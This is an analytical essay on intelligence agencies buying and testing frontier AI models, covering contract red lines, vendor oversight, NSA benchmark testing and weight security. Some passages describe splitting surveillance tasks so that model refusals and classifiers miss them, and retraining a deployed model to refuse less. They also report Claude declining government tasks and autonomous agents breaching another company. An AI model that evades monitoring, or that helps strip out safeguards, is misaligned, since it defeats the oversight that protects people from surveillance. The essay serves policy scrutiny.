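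Accounts differ on whether OpenAI ever agreed to the phrase. Biddle found it in an updated version of the 2025 prototype deal, labelled "P00003". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicates that they agreed that day to an expanded "P00003". OpenAI and the Pentagon call the version containing the phrase a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording.

Some facts count against that account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received carried the word "draft". A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that this version was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. But a government office can easily send out the wrong file, and its lawyer can just as easily repeat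 the mistake. The records therefore show that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but not that OpenAI promised one. The Pentagon is also a different customer from the NSA or the CIA, whose requests to developers remain secret.

The D.C. Circuit cited cases in which Claude had reportedly declined government tasks, and Anthropic later resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If the tasks were proper, Anthropic was fixing mistakes, as a supplier should. Without knowing the tasks, outsiders can't tell whether it also gave way on something that mattered. The Pentagon would like to prevent such refusals. Lawfare describes contract language that would bar AI systems from refusing to produce data or analyses on the basis of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

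Model refusals would be a poor way to enforce the limit that caused the dispute. A model that receives a table of phone locations can't determine whether the owners are American, where the agency got the table, or how the agency will use the answer. An analyst can also split the work into requests that each look harmless, such as sorting the records by time, finding phones that were often together, and matching those phones with addresses. Someone has to see the whole task and know where the data came from to recognise it as surveillance.

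### What a vendor can see on a classified network

When a model runs on a classified network, its developer depends on the agency to look for misuse, so the developer can hardly tell whether the agency is keeping to the contract.

Anthropic's public position on how much it can oversee the Pentagon's use of Claude has been unclear. In February one person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic could see how the Pentagon used Claude and was confident that it followed the rules. Another doubted that the company could see enough to be comfortable with every use. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that by May Anthropic was arguing in court that it had no way to control its models once they were running in classified settings. These statements do not strictly conflict, because a company can see some of what happens without being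 able to stop it. But Anthropic benefited from seeming well informed in February and powerless in May.

The court case is better evidence of how much control Anthropic has. The government claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but later abandoned the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It had good reason to keep that argument if it could prove it. The court still ruled against Anthropic, because the company trains the model and could in theory issue updates. On this account, Anthropic influences the model mostly before the agency receives it. The company can train limits into the next version, but it can't switch off the current one when it learns of a misuse.

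OpenAI makes a stronger claim, that its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. These are programs that examine what goes into or comes out of the model and flag anything that looks forbidden. If a classifier flagged a request to compare a list of Americans with their travel records, a cleared OpenAI employee would have to read the request, find out its purpose and decide whether the contract forbids it, because the classifier can't do the last two steps by itself. OpenAI has since conceded, in its July principles, that it may see little in the most sensitive settings, and the one contract section that might show how its oversight works is secret.

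The engineers whom Anthropic reportedly placed inside the NSA could learn more about how the agency uses Mythos than any software could detect, because they know the people and can ask what a task is for. But their job was to make Mythos useful to the agency, and the classification rules would stop them from telling most of their colleagues about a doubtful use. Knowledge of a breach might therefore not spread beyond one worried engineer.

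A supplier that does discover a breach can end the contract, as OpenAI says it could. How well this threat works depends on the chance of discovery. In the earlier example, a model worth V competes with a rival's model worth W, switching costs K, and the limits cost the agency L. The agency loses V − W + K if the supplier leaves. Let p be the chance that the supplier finds out about a breach and leaves. An agency that cares only about its own advantage will keep to the limits if:

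L ≤ p(V − W + K)

With V at 10, W at 8 and K at 1, the agency would agree to limits that impose a burden of up to 3. But if the supplier would discover only one breach in ten, the agency will obey only limits with a burden of 0.3 or less. It may therefore sign a limit it does not intend to keep. The calculation overstates the danger, because real agencies have lawyers, inspectors and many employees who would obey a contract for its own sake. It still shows why the NSA's acceptance of a limit that burdens it little is easier to believe than a promise to give up something valuable would be.

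The military's use of Claude in early 2026 shows how little a supplier may learn about what a customer does with its model. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's technology in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban. This would not violate Anthropic's two exceptions if people chose the final targets. But the company would struggle to find out whether they chose carefully or simply approved a list the model had produced.

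### Who has the leverage

The Pentagon could not have put much pressure on Anthropic by withholding its business. According to the Pentagon's AI office, the company's July 2025 award had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The award covered two years, so it could average at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its sales were running at $14 billion a year, and $100 million was about 0.7 per cent of that. By May sales were running at more than $47 billion a year, and the share had fallen to about 0.2 per cent.

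| | Run rate | Full $200 million ceiling | Average per year over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The government's main power over Anthropic was its ability to damage the company's other business. Hegseth announced on 27 February that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do commercial business with Anthropic. Many large firms work for the Pentagon, including Amazon, whose cloud carried Claude onto classified networks. If Anthropic had lost customers who provided a tenth of its revenue, it would have lost $1.4 billion a year, 14 times the most the contract could have paid per year on average.

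Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that if a model does not suit the government, it can decline to buy it without applying a label that damages the seller's reputation (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). A customer that can punish the seller, as an ordinary customer cannot, may get a limit removed even when it could not do so by bargaining over price.

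Anthropic kept growing despite the punishment. Its revenue run rate more than tripled between February and May, and on 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Harris and Cho report that some defence contractors stopped using Anthropic's models early on, while others waited to see how the conflict ended. Anthropic told the courts that the government was harming it irreparably. Its sales might have grown faster without the dispute, but these figures show little sign of severe damage. Judge Lin's order in March, which suspended part of the government's action, may have prevented some damage. A smaller company without millions of other customers would have been more vulnerable.

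The government was also buying from Anthropic again. On 27 October, Business Today reports, the company announced a 40 per cent discount for federal, state and local bodies, which by its own estimate could save the US government $1 billion. If the whole saving comes from the discount, agencies would pay $1.5 billion for services listed at $2.5 billion. The report gives no period for the estimate, but $1.5 billion is seven and a half times the ceiling on the Pentagon contract. Sales on that scale would give the government more commercial leverage over Anthropic than the Pentagon had in February.

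The NSA, however, needed the model, which gave it a reason to accept Anthropic's terms. Mythos could run on the agencies' older chips, and losing it would have hurt the agency. That probably explains Wiles's permission better than any change of heart about Anthropic's principles. The NSA would have less reason to accept the company's terms once a similarly capable rival model could run on its networks, and the $9 billion for new chips is meant to make that possible.

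## Whether an agency that buys models can test them fairly

In the summer of 2026 the NSA was asking AI companies for their models. It was also taking on the job of deciding which models are so good at hacking that the government should examine them early, which President Trump gave the agency's director in an executive order on 2 June. A developer that hands over an unreleased model therefore can't be sure whether the NSA will only test it or will also want to use it.

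### What the order of 2 June requires

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring every model. It gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) 60 days to develop a classified one that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". A task might be to find a hidden flaw in a program and use it to break in. The departments also had to set the threshold a model must pass to count as a "covered frontier model".

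The director of the NSA makes this determination and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials. The wording is slightly unclear about whether he determines where the threshold lies, whether a particular model passes it, or both. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to be both. Commerce officials advise on the design of the benchmark, but the director does not have to consult them about the determination. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does not appear in the order.

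The rest of the programme is optional for developers. They may ask whether a model they are still building would be covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose "trusted partners", such as banks or utilities, that get the model early to strengthen their defences. But they can't decline to have a model labelled as covered. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA decides which models are covered "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Once a model was on sale, the NSA could presumably label it even if its developer had never taken part in the programme.

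The label does not by itself prohibit anything. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order rules out any compulsory licence or approval, although some officials had compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The order would give the NSA no power to delay the release of a covered model it found alarming.

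The government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. If a company plans to give a model to banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could start testing it on 1 September. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump called off the signing because he feared for the American lead over China. Breaking Defense reports that his adviser David Sacks said the shorter period let companies take part "without delaying new model releases".

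The departments share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer might therefore get a full list of the tasks its model solved, or hear nothing.

A White House official said the departments finished the framework by their August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). On 4 August the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Fortune reported that the public and much of the industry don't know the threshold or who the trusted partners are (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

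In September the framework was still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive", but he did not say what the testers found.

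Companies may also feel pressure to take part, even though participation is voluntary. Later in June the government forced Anthropic to disable a new model, citing security concerns (Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*). It used other powers, but a company that saw this might decide it was prudent to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the episode affects companies' willingness to comply.

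### Whether access for testing also serves buying

In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, asked for access to all models while discussing the White House's new directives, which include the testing programme. Defense One reports that he also said the models' rapid improvement was driving a more aggressive effort to obtain and deploy them. Bennet (2026), in *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access*, described the strategy as a way to speed up the NSA's acquisition of AI. Kosiba did not say whether any company had yet supplied an unreleased model.

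His superiors had given him reason to combine the two aims. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11. It requires the agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service, and to do so without delay, according to Defense One. The NSA therefore has to find out how dangerous a new model is and also get such models to its analysts quickly. The quickest way to get a model to analysts would be to keep using the copy the agency had received for testing.

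No public rule prevents this. The order allows a developer's grant of access to be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and "use". A requirement on use could limit the government to testing the model, but the order does not require that limit, and the terms that would contain it are in the unpublished framework. The order also directs CISA to help government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get covered models "where appropriate". A covered model is therefore both one to be careful with and one that agencies might want.

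A rule limiting the NSA to testing could require it to delete its copy of a model after 30 days and forbid it to run the model on intercepted messages. The results of the tests would be harder to control. Suppose the testers use a model to search 50 widely used programs for flaws, and it finds 20 that the makers don't know about. After deleting the model, the NSA would still know about the flaws. It could report them so that the makers can fix them, or keep some secret and use them to break into foreign computers.

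The government has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh disclosing a flaw against the value of keeping it secret. Senator Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would make the agencies check whether this process can handle the number of flaws that AI is now finding. Testers could avoid the problem by using only programs with known flaws, but they would then learn little about whether the model can find new ones, the ability that made Anthropic hold back Mythos.

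An agency's interest in getting models could distort its tests in two opposite ways. The first is by favoring a low threshold for which models are covered. Suppose ten new models are due next year and the benchmark has 100 tasks. A threshold of 60 tasks would cover three of the models. A threshold of 40 would cover seven and let the NSA ask for early access to four more, which gives it a reason, as a buyer, to prefer 40. Safety advocates might welcome the lower threshold too, because it errs on the side of caution.

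Once the NSA has a model, however, it would test it more gently because it wants the developer to volunteer the next one too, and a developer that receives a harsh report can decline. The British institute also relies on developers to volunteer models, but it has no intelligence work that needs them. A buyer might therefore test too many models and criticise them too little. This prediction is based on incentives, and there are no published results to check it against.

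Testing also improves the NSA's position as a customer. A supplier can insist on limits only while its model is clearly better than the best substitute. An agency that has tried every supplier's unreleased models knows how they compare before the suppliers do, and can time its negotiations accordingly.

The programme leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the day the White House told developers about the exclusion, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that the administration wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*). That policy is a simpler explanation for the exclusion than the idea that the programme's real purpose is access, though the exclusion would fit that idea too, because the NSA can download open-weight models without anyone's permission. The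 exclusion is still a serious gap in the testing, since a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after people have copied it.

### What happened to the Commerce Department's testing centre

CAISI had been testing models well before the order. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

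The centre depends on agreements with developers for access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would do the same, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The new agreements built on the earlier ones, which the department had renegotiated to fit the administration's policies (ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

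The tests were to cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, TRAINS, a group that CAISI oversees, would run them with help from several departments, including Defense and Energy. So before the order, a civilian body already had agreements with five large developers and a way to use military expertise.

Officials were already fighting over who should do this work. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) reported in May that Commerce officials and national security aides were at odds, and quoted an unnamed source who called it a "knife fight". According to Defense One (2026), the White House had proposed an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, and Commerce was resisting. The page about the three agreements disappeared from Commerce's website within a week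 of the 5 May announcement. Lawfare, citing the Washington Post, attributes this to White House "sensitivity". Later that month, people familiar with a draft executive order expected the NSA to handle classified testing (Nextgov/FCW, *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*).

The order settled part of the dispute in the NSA's favour by giving its director the final decision on which models have dangerous hacking abilities. This change weakened CAISI's position and plainly results from the NSA's new role. CAISI kept its agreements, and the order does not affect its work on biological and chemical risks.

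A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government put the order into effect, though CAISI would go on testing internally. The report, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays, rests on unnamed sources. The timing connects the instruction with the order, and so indirectly with the NSA, but the instruction came from the White House, and no report shows that the NSA asked for it. Officials were increasingly worried that criminals might use the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which could have led them to the same decision even if CAISI had kept the whole job.

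Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's public reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to let CAISI publish where possible.

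Some of the centre's work still becomes public. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with the centre, by then renamed CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and that Scale tested about 30 models on it. Scale, not the centre, published the results. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), opened a separate platform in July for grading models in selected areas.

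The centre's leadership troubles began before the order. In April the administration hired a former Anthropic researcher as director and removed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). No report links either departure, or the centre's budget of $10 million a year, to the NSA. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the administration for the "gutting of agencies" more generally. That explanation fits the events in April better than an NSA takeover does.

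In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften its findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. If the account is right, the centre has lost some independence to the president's staff rather than to the NSA.

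The intelligence community's influence over AI policy has grown in other ways. In the autumn Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon's Emil Michael showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He feared that privacy, civil rights and consumer protection would get less attention.

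### Whether the benchmark has to be secret

Benchmarks contain mistakes, and outsiders often find them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Those methods could miss a serious error along the way. A hacking benchmark could have a similar fault.

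Suppose the threshold is 50 tasks out of 100 and a model passes 55. In ten of those 55, the target program crashed for an unrelated reason, and the scoring software counted the crash as a successful attack. The model solved only 45 tasks and should not be covered. An engineer with the records might find the fault in an afternoon, but a developer that learns only the verdict would not know where to look. The opposite error, in which a dangerous model scores too low, is worse for the public, and the developer would have no reason to complain.

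Liu's main criticism is that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, and nobody outside the agency has the expertise to catch errors. The secrecy also worries Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. A business hoping to become a trusted partner also has an interest in knowing the criteria, because a rival on the list may get a powerful model weeks earlier.

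Defenders of the arrangement make a strong argument that the NSA has the expertise to test models. It breaks into foreign networks and defends American military ones, so it knows which attacks would work against a well-guarded target. A civilian tester might overrate an attack that any competent defence would stop. Lawfare calls it sensible to involve the intelligence community for this reason, but adds that CAISI had a head start in building a testing operation.

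Publishing the tasks could also help attackers. A criminal could use a list of what each model can do to choose one. Some tasks might reveal methods the NSA uses itself, or flaws that nobody has fixed. Max Fenkell of Scale gives another reason not to publish the tasks. Models learn from widely distributed tests and then score well on them without being any better at the work, so a government needs questions that no model has seen. Cairncross also objects to fixed rules, because he thinks any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

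These reasons justify keeping only some parts of the process secret. Scale kept DualChem's questions from the models but told the public how many there are, who wrote and checked them, and how well the models did (the best got about 67 per cent right). The NSA could similarly keep its tasks secret but describe in general terms what its benchmark measures, who checks the scoring and how a developer can object, none of which would help a hacker. Cairncross's worry about speed applies far more to the tasks and the threshold, which may need frequent changes, than to a right to object.

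Developers could also challenge a result without publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic have staff with security clearances, and the NSA could show them the records of a disputed test in a secure room. A small company without cleared staff would need someone with a clearance to review the records on its behalf. The order allows officials to share such records but does not require them to.

### What the proposed remedies would change

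Current proposals address different parts of the problem. Warner's bill would require testing and move some decisions to the Commerce Department. Liu wants outside experts to check the models, and Budd wants CAISI to remain a second tester.

| | Who decides what counts as dangerous | Who tests | How a developer could object | Limit on operational use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | NSA director | NSA, with other agencies | No stated procedure | Depends on the secret framework |
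| Warner | Board inside NIST | NSA, plus outsiders who use its test-bed | Can contest registration | None in the testing provisions |
| Federation of American Scientists | NSA director | Government-funded research centres | Could point to an outside assessment | Not among its two proposals |
| Budd | NSA director | NSA and CAISI | Could point to CAISI's published work | Not mentioned |

Warner's bill would require a developer to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused would get a week's notice to withdraw the model and comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The bill also covers serious risks to public health, safety and the economy, whereas the June order covers only hacking.

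The bill would take the job of defining dangerous abilities away from the NSA's director. A new board at NIST would develop the process for deciding which abilities pose a serious risk, and would decide by majority vote. Its members would need top-secret clearances and would come from several agencies, including the NSA, and from outside the government. They could not take part in votes from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". The drafters probably had AI companies in mind, but the rule might also keep the NSA's representative from voting on a lower threshold if it would bring the agency more models.

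On access, however, the bill would make the conflict worse. The NSA would receive the weights of every American frontier model that came to market, whether or not it had a contract with the developer. With the weights and the supporting software, the agency could run the model on its own classified network. The testing provisions neither require the agency to delete its copy nor forbid its analysts to use it. Warner could have written a rule for the tests similar to the one in the bill's pilot for sharing intelligence with AI companies, which forbids the NSA to choose participants in a way that gives any of them an advantage in government purchasing.

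The test-bed in the bill would help somewhat. The NSA would have to let other agencies, critical infrastructure operators and qualified independent experts try models in a secure setting before release. They could then judge whether the NSA's own report was too mild. The experts could publish their findings except where this would reveal classified or proprietary information.

Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit organisations, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that already have secure buildings and cleared staff. They do not depend on the developers for money, so they have no stake in pleasing them. But the Pentagon would choose the assessors, and by Liu's own account they already work under contract to it, so they would be financially tied to the buyer. They could still catch technical errors, such as the miscounted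 crashes, because a laboratory gains nothing from bad scoring. They would be less dependable on questions where the NSA strongly wanted a particular answer, such as how low to set the threshold.

Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would make it harder for officials to reward friendly companies with early access, but they would not affect the NSA's own access, which comes before the partners'.

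Budd's request is modest, but it would preserve a tester that does not collect intelligence. If the NSA and CAISI each missed a dangerous ability in 30 per cent of models, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it in 9 per cent. If they relied on the same secret benchmark, their mistakes would tend to coincide, and that figure could be close to 30 per cent. CAISI would therefore need its own tests. It would also need freedom to report a disagreement, which may be difficult for a centre whose staff informally answer to the White House.

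No one in this group proposes a rule that directly separates testing from use. Such a rule could bar the NSA's operational staff from the test copies and require the agency to delete them on time and submit every newly found flaw to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Analysts would then have to wait until the NSA bought the model in the ordinary way, which conflicts with the instruction in NSPM-11 to supply models without delay. Outsiders could not check whether the agency obeyed, but the congressional intelligence committees could if the rule also required the NSA to log who ran each test copy and on what.

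## Whether buying makes AI companies and their models more secure

An agency that relies on a model would suffer if China copied the model, so the agency has a reason to help the developer protect it. But the NSA also advises companies that sell it nothing, so buying makes a developer more secure only if the developer gets something as a supplier that it would not get otherwise.

### Warnings and guidance for any developer

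On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying the abilities of American models by "distillation". A company does this by putting a very large number of questions to a rival's model and training its own model on the answers. Its model acquires some of the same skills without the company ever obtaining the rival's weights. The six companies extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models work with, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

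The Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on that day, yet the company got the same public warning as its rivals. The agencies may have told some companies more in private.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which the White House had made a similar accusation and promised to share information about the campaigns. A Lawfare article welcomed the speed of the response but found the promised measures underwhelming.

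Much of the NSA's work with developers goes through its AI Security Center, which it set up in 2023. In September 2024 an NSA official, Kristina Walter, told The Washington Times (2024) that the agency was forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies" to share what it knew about foreign states that were targeting or misusing AI. It chose partners by their importance to national security, though one might expect the centre to favour companies that sell to the government, because its main task is to secure AI in national security systems and among defence suppliers (NSA, 2025). The NSA was seeking these partnerships two months before Anthropic announced Claude's arrival on classified networks, which is the best-documented sale of a frontier model to the agencies.

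Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, made this help more formal. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Companies do not have to be suppliers to take part. The agencies can share intelligence about threats, help to vet staff, improve the security of data centres and run joint red-team exercises, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* adds that the NSA's centre could support security research that companies could not do alone.

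Government Executive (2026) reports that the memorandum also directs the FBI and other bodies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies so that national security staff get new models faster. A developer that accepts help vetting its engineers may soon be asked for access to its next model.

Anyone can read the NSA's published guidance, including a document issued on 16 October on preparing for and responding to incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". The NSA presumably wrote it for developers, since an agency that only runs finished models does no such training. Developers had a recent example, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its autonomous agents had breached another AI company, Hugging Face.

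### What a contract adds

As a customer, an intelligence agency can insist on security measures that it could otherwise only recommend. The NSA and its foreign counterparts advise AI buyers to limit the supplier's use of their data for training, keep that data in a separate part of the cloud and secure a right to audit, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. They also recommend asking for an "AI Bill of Materials", a list of the components in a system.

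Most of these terms protect the buyer. A ban on training with an agency's data keeps its secrets out of the next model, but it doesn't stop a spy from copying the weights on the developer's servers. A right to audit might do more, depending on what it covers. An agency that may inspect the developer's whole business could find a weakness and demand a repair, but one that may inspect only the system installed for it will learn nothing about the research computers where the developer keeps its newest model. The public record does not show which of these rights, if either, the intelligence agencies have obtained from OpenAI or Anthropic. The CIA's 2013 cloud contract is not encouraging, since the agency gave bidders no credit for exceeding the minimum security requirements.

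The NSA sometimes buys a product to examine it. At the 2024 conference where Walter gave her interview, an NSA official described hackers who were targeting a particular company's technology. The agency bought one of the devices for its experts to study while four industry partners worked on reducing the threat. That purchase plainly served security, but a customer that uses a model through a cloud service sees only its answers and can't take it apart as the NSA can a device.

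Government purchases can also delay security fixes. Under NSPM-11, a supplier must get permission before it switches off, weakens or alters an AI system that the armed forces rely on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The rule protects the military from a supplier that switches off its model during a dispute. But a security fix also alters the system, so a developer could fix a flaw in its public service the day it finds it, while the military's copy stayed vulnerable until an official approved the change. Waiting may be sensible, because updates can break other things.

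The contracts also don't give a developer much financial reason to improve its security, because they are so small compared with its other sales. Anthropic would want to protect its weights for the sake of its other customers even if it had never dealt with the CIA.

### Former intelligence officers at the labs

Developers also hire people who know how spies work. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report, which cites a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include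 David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

Part of the threat is recruitment. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they joined. A former counterintelligence officer has seen such approaches before and may notice one that an engineer would miss.

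A company can hire a retired officer without selling anything to the officer's old agency. Meta was not among the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements, but it keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The value of what the companies own explains these precautions better than their government contracts do.

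The hires may also have drawbacks. Someone who spent twenty years at the CIA may find it harder to refuse the agency a favour, or to believe that it would misuse a model. That would add to the pressure on suppliers to stay quiet, though the report contains no example of this. The agencies also lose experienced people, whose help they may need to protect the same companies.

### A second copy of the weights

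Installing a model on a classified network puts a copy of its weights on servers there. That copy is probably harder to steal than the developer's own, because the network has no outside connection and only cleared staff can reach it. Chinese companies cannot distil it either, because they cannot send it questions. But the developer keeps other copies for its public service and research, and the installation does not change the systems that hold them, so a thief could steal the weights from there instead.

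Suppose a spy service has a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 1 per cent chance of stealing them from the classified network. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95%

The second copy makes theft slightly more likely, no matter how well it is guarded. To keep the model as secure as it was before the sale, the developer's own risk of theft would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 4. The agency could achieve this by, for instance, helping to vet the developer's staff, but under NSPM-11 it can offer the same help to a company that sells it nothing.

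Little is publicly known about who controls the copy of a model that runs on classified systems. Claude's ran on AWS's servers, and Anthropic says it did not control that copy, while OpenAI says it keeps control of its safety software. Under the rule against unapproved changes, the government decides when a supplier may modify a military system. Horizon reported in June that the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking command, were using technical help from the AI Security Center to study how to run leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems.

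None of this shows whether agency staff can open or copy the weights. An analyst doesn't need them to use Claude, but a server administrator might be able to reach them. An agency that could inspect the weights might look for signs that someone had tampered with the model. It could also retrain the model to refuse less, which would remove the developer's limits without the developer's knowledge. A contract could allow inspection and forbid retraining, but the relevant terms are secret.

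### What Mythos found in classified systems

Classified networks may also be less secure than their reputation suggests. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

Twelve days later an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which SecurityWeek published as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

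A model could find a serious flaw in a system in an hour but need a week to break in, or never manage it, because the flaw may be hard to exploit and other defenses may stop the attack. The official corrected Warner on the speed of any break-in, but did not say how many systems had flaws and did not deny that Mythos eventually got into some of them.

Both accounts have weaknesses. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him, and he had a reason to stress the danger because he wants compulsory testing of such models. The official's government had just learned of flaws in its secret networks and had a reason to play them down. Details also changed in later coverage. Warner had spoken of "our" classified systems, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*, citing The Economist, describes them as the NSA's own. *Anthropic’s Mythos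 found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) stresses that the agencies were probing their own defences and that nobody has claimed a real intrusion.

Even on the modest account, the weights could be at greater risk of theft. If the chance of theft from the classified network in the earlier example were 3 per cent instead of 1, the combined risk would rise to almost 8 per cent. No one has said whether the tested systems held copies of AI models.

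The exercise helped the government, which could now repair the flaws. But it came about through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software with selected partners, and such a test does not require a purchase. Anthropic was also giving the help, and would have gained some security itself only if the agencies fixed systems that held its model or told it about flaws in software it also used.

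### Flaws to report or to keep

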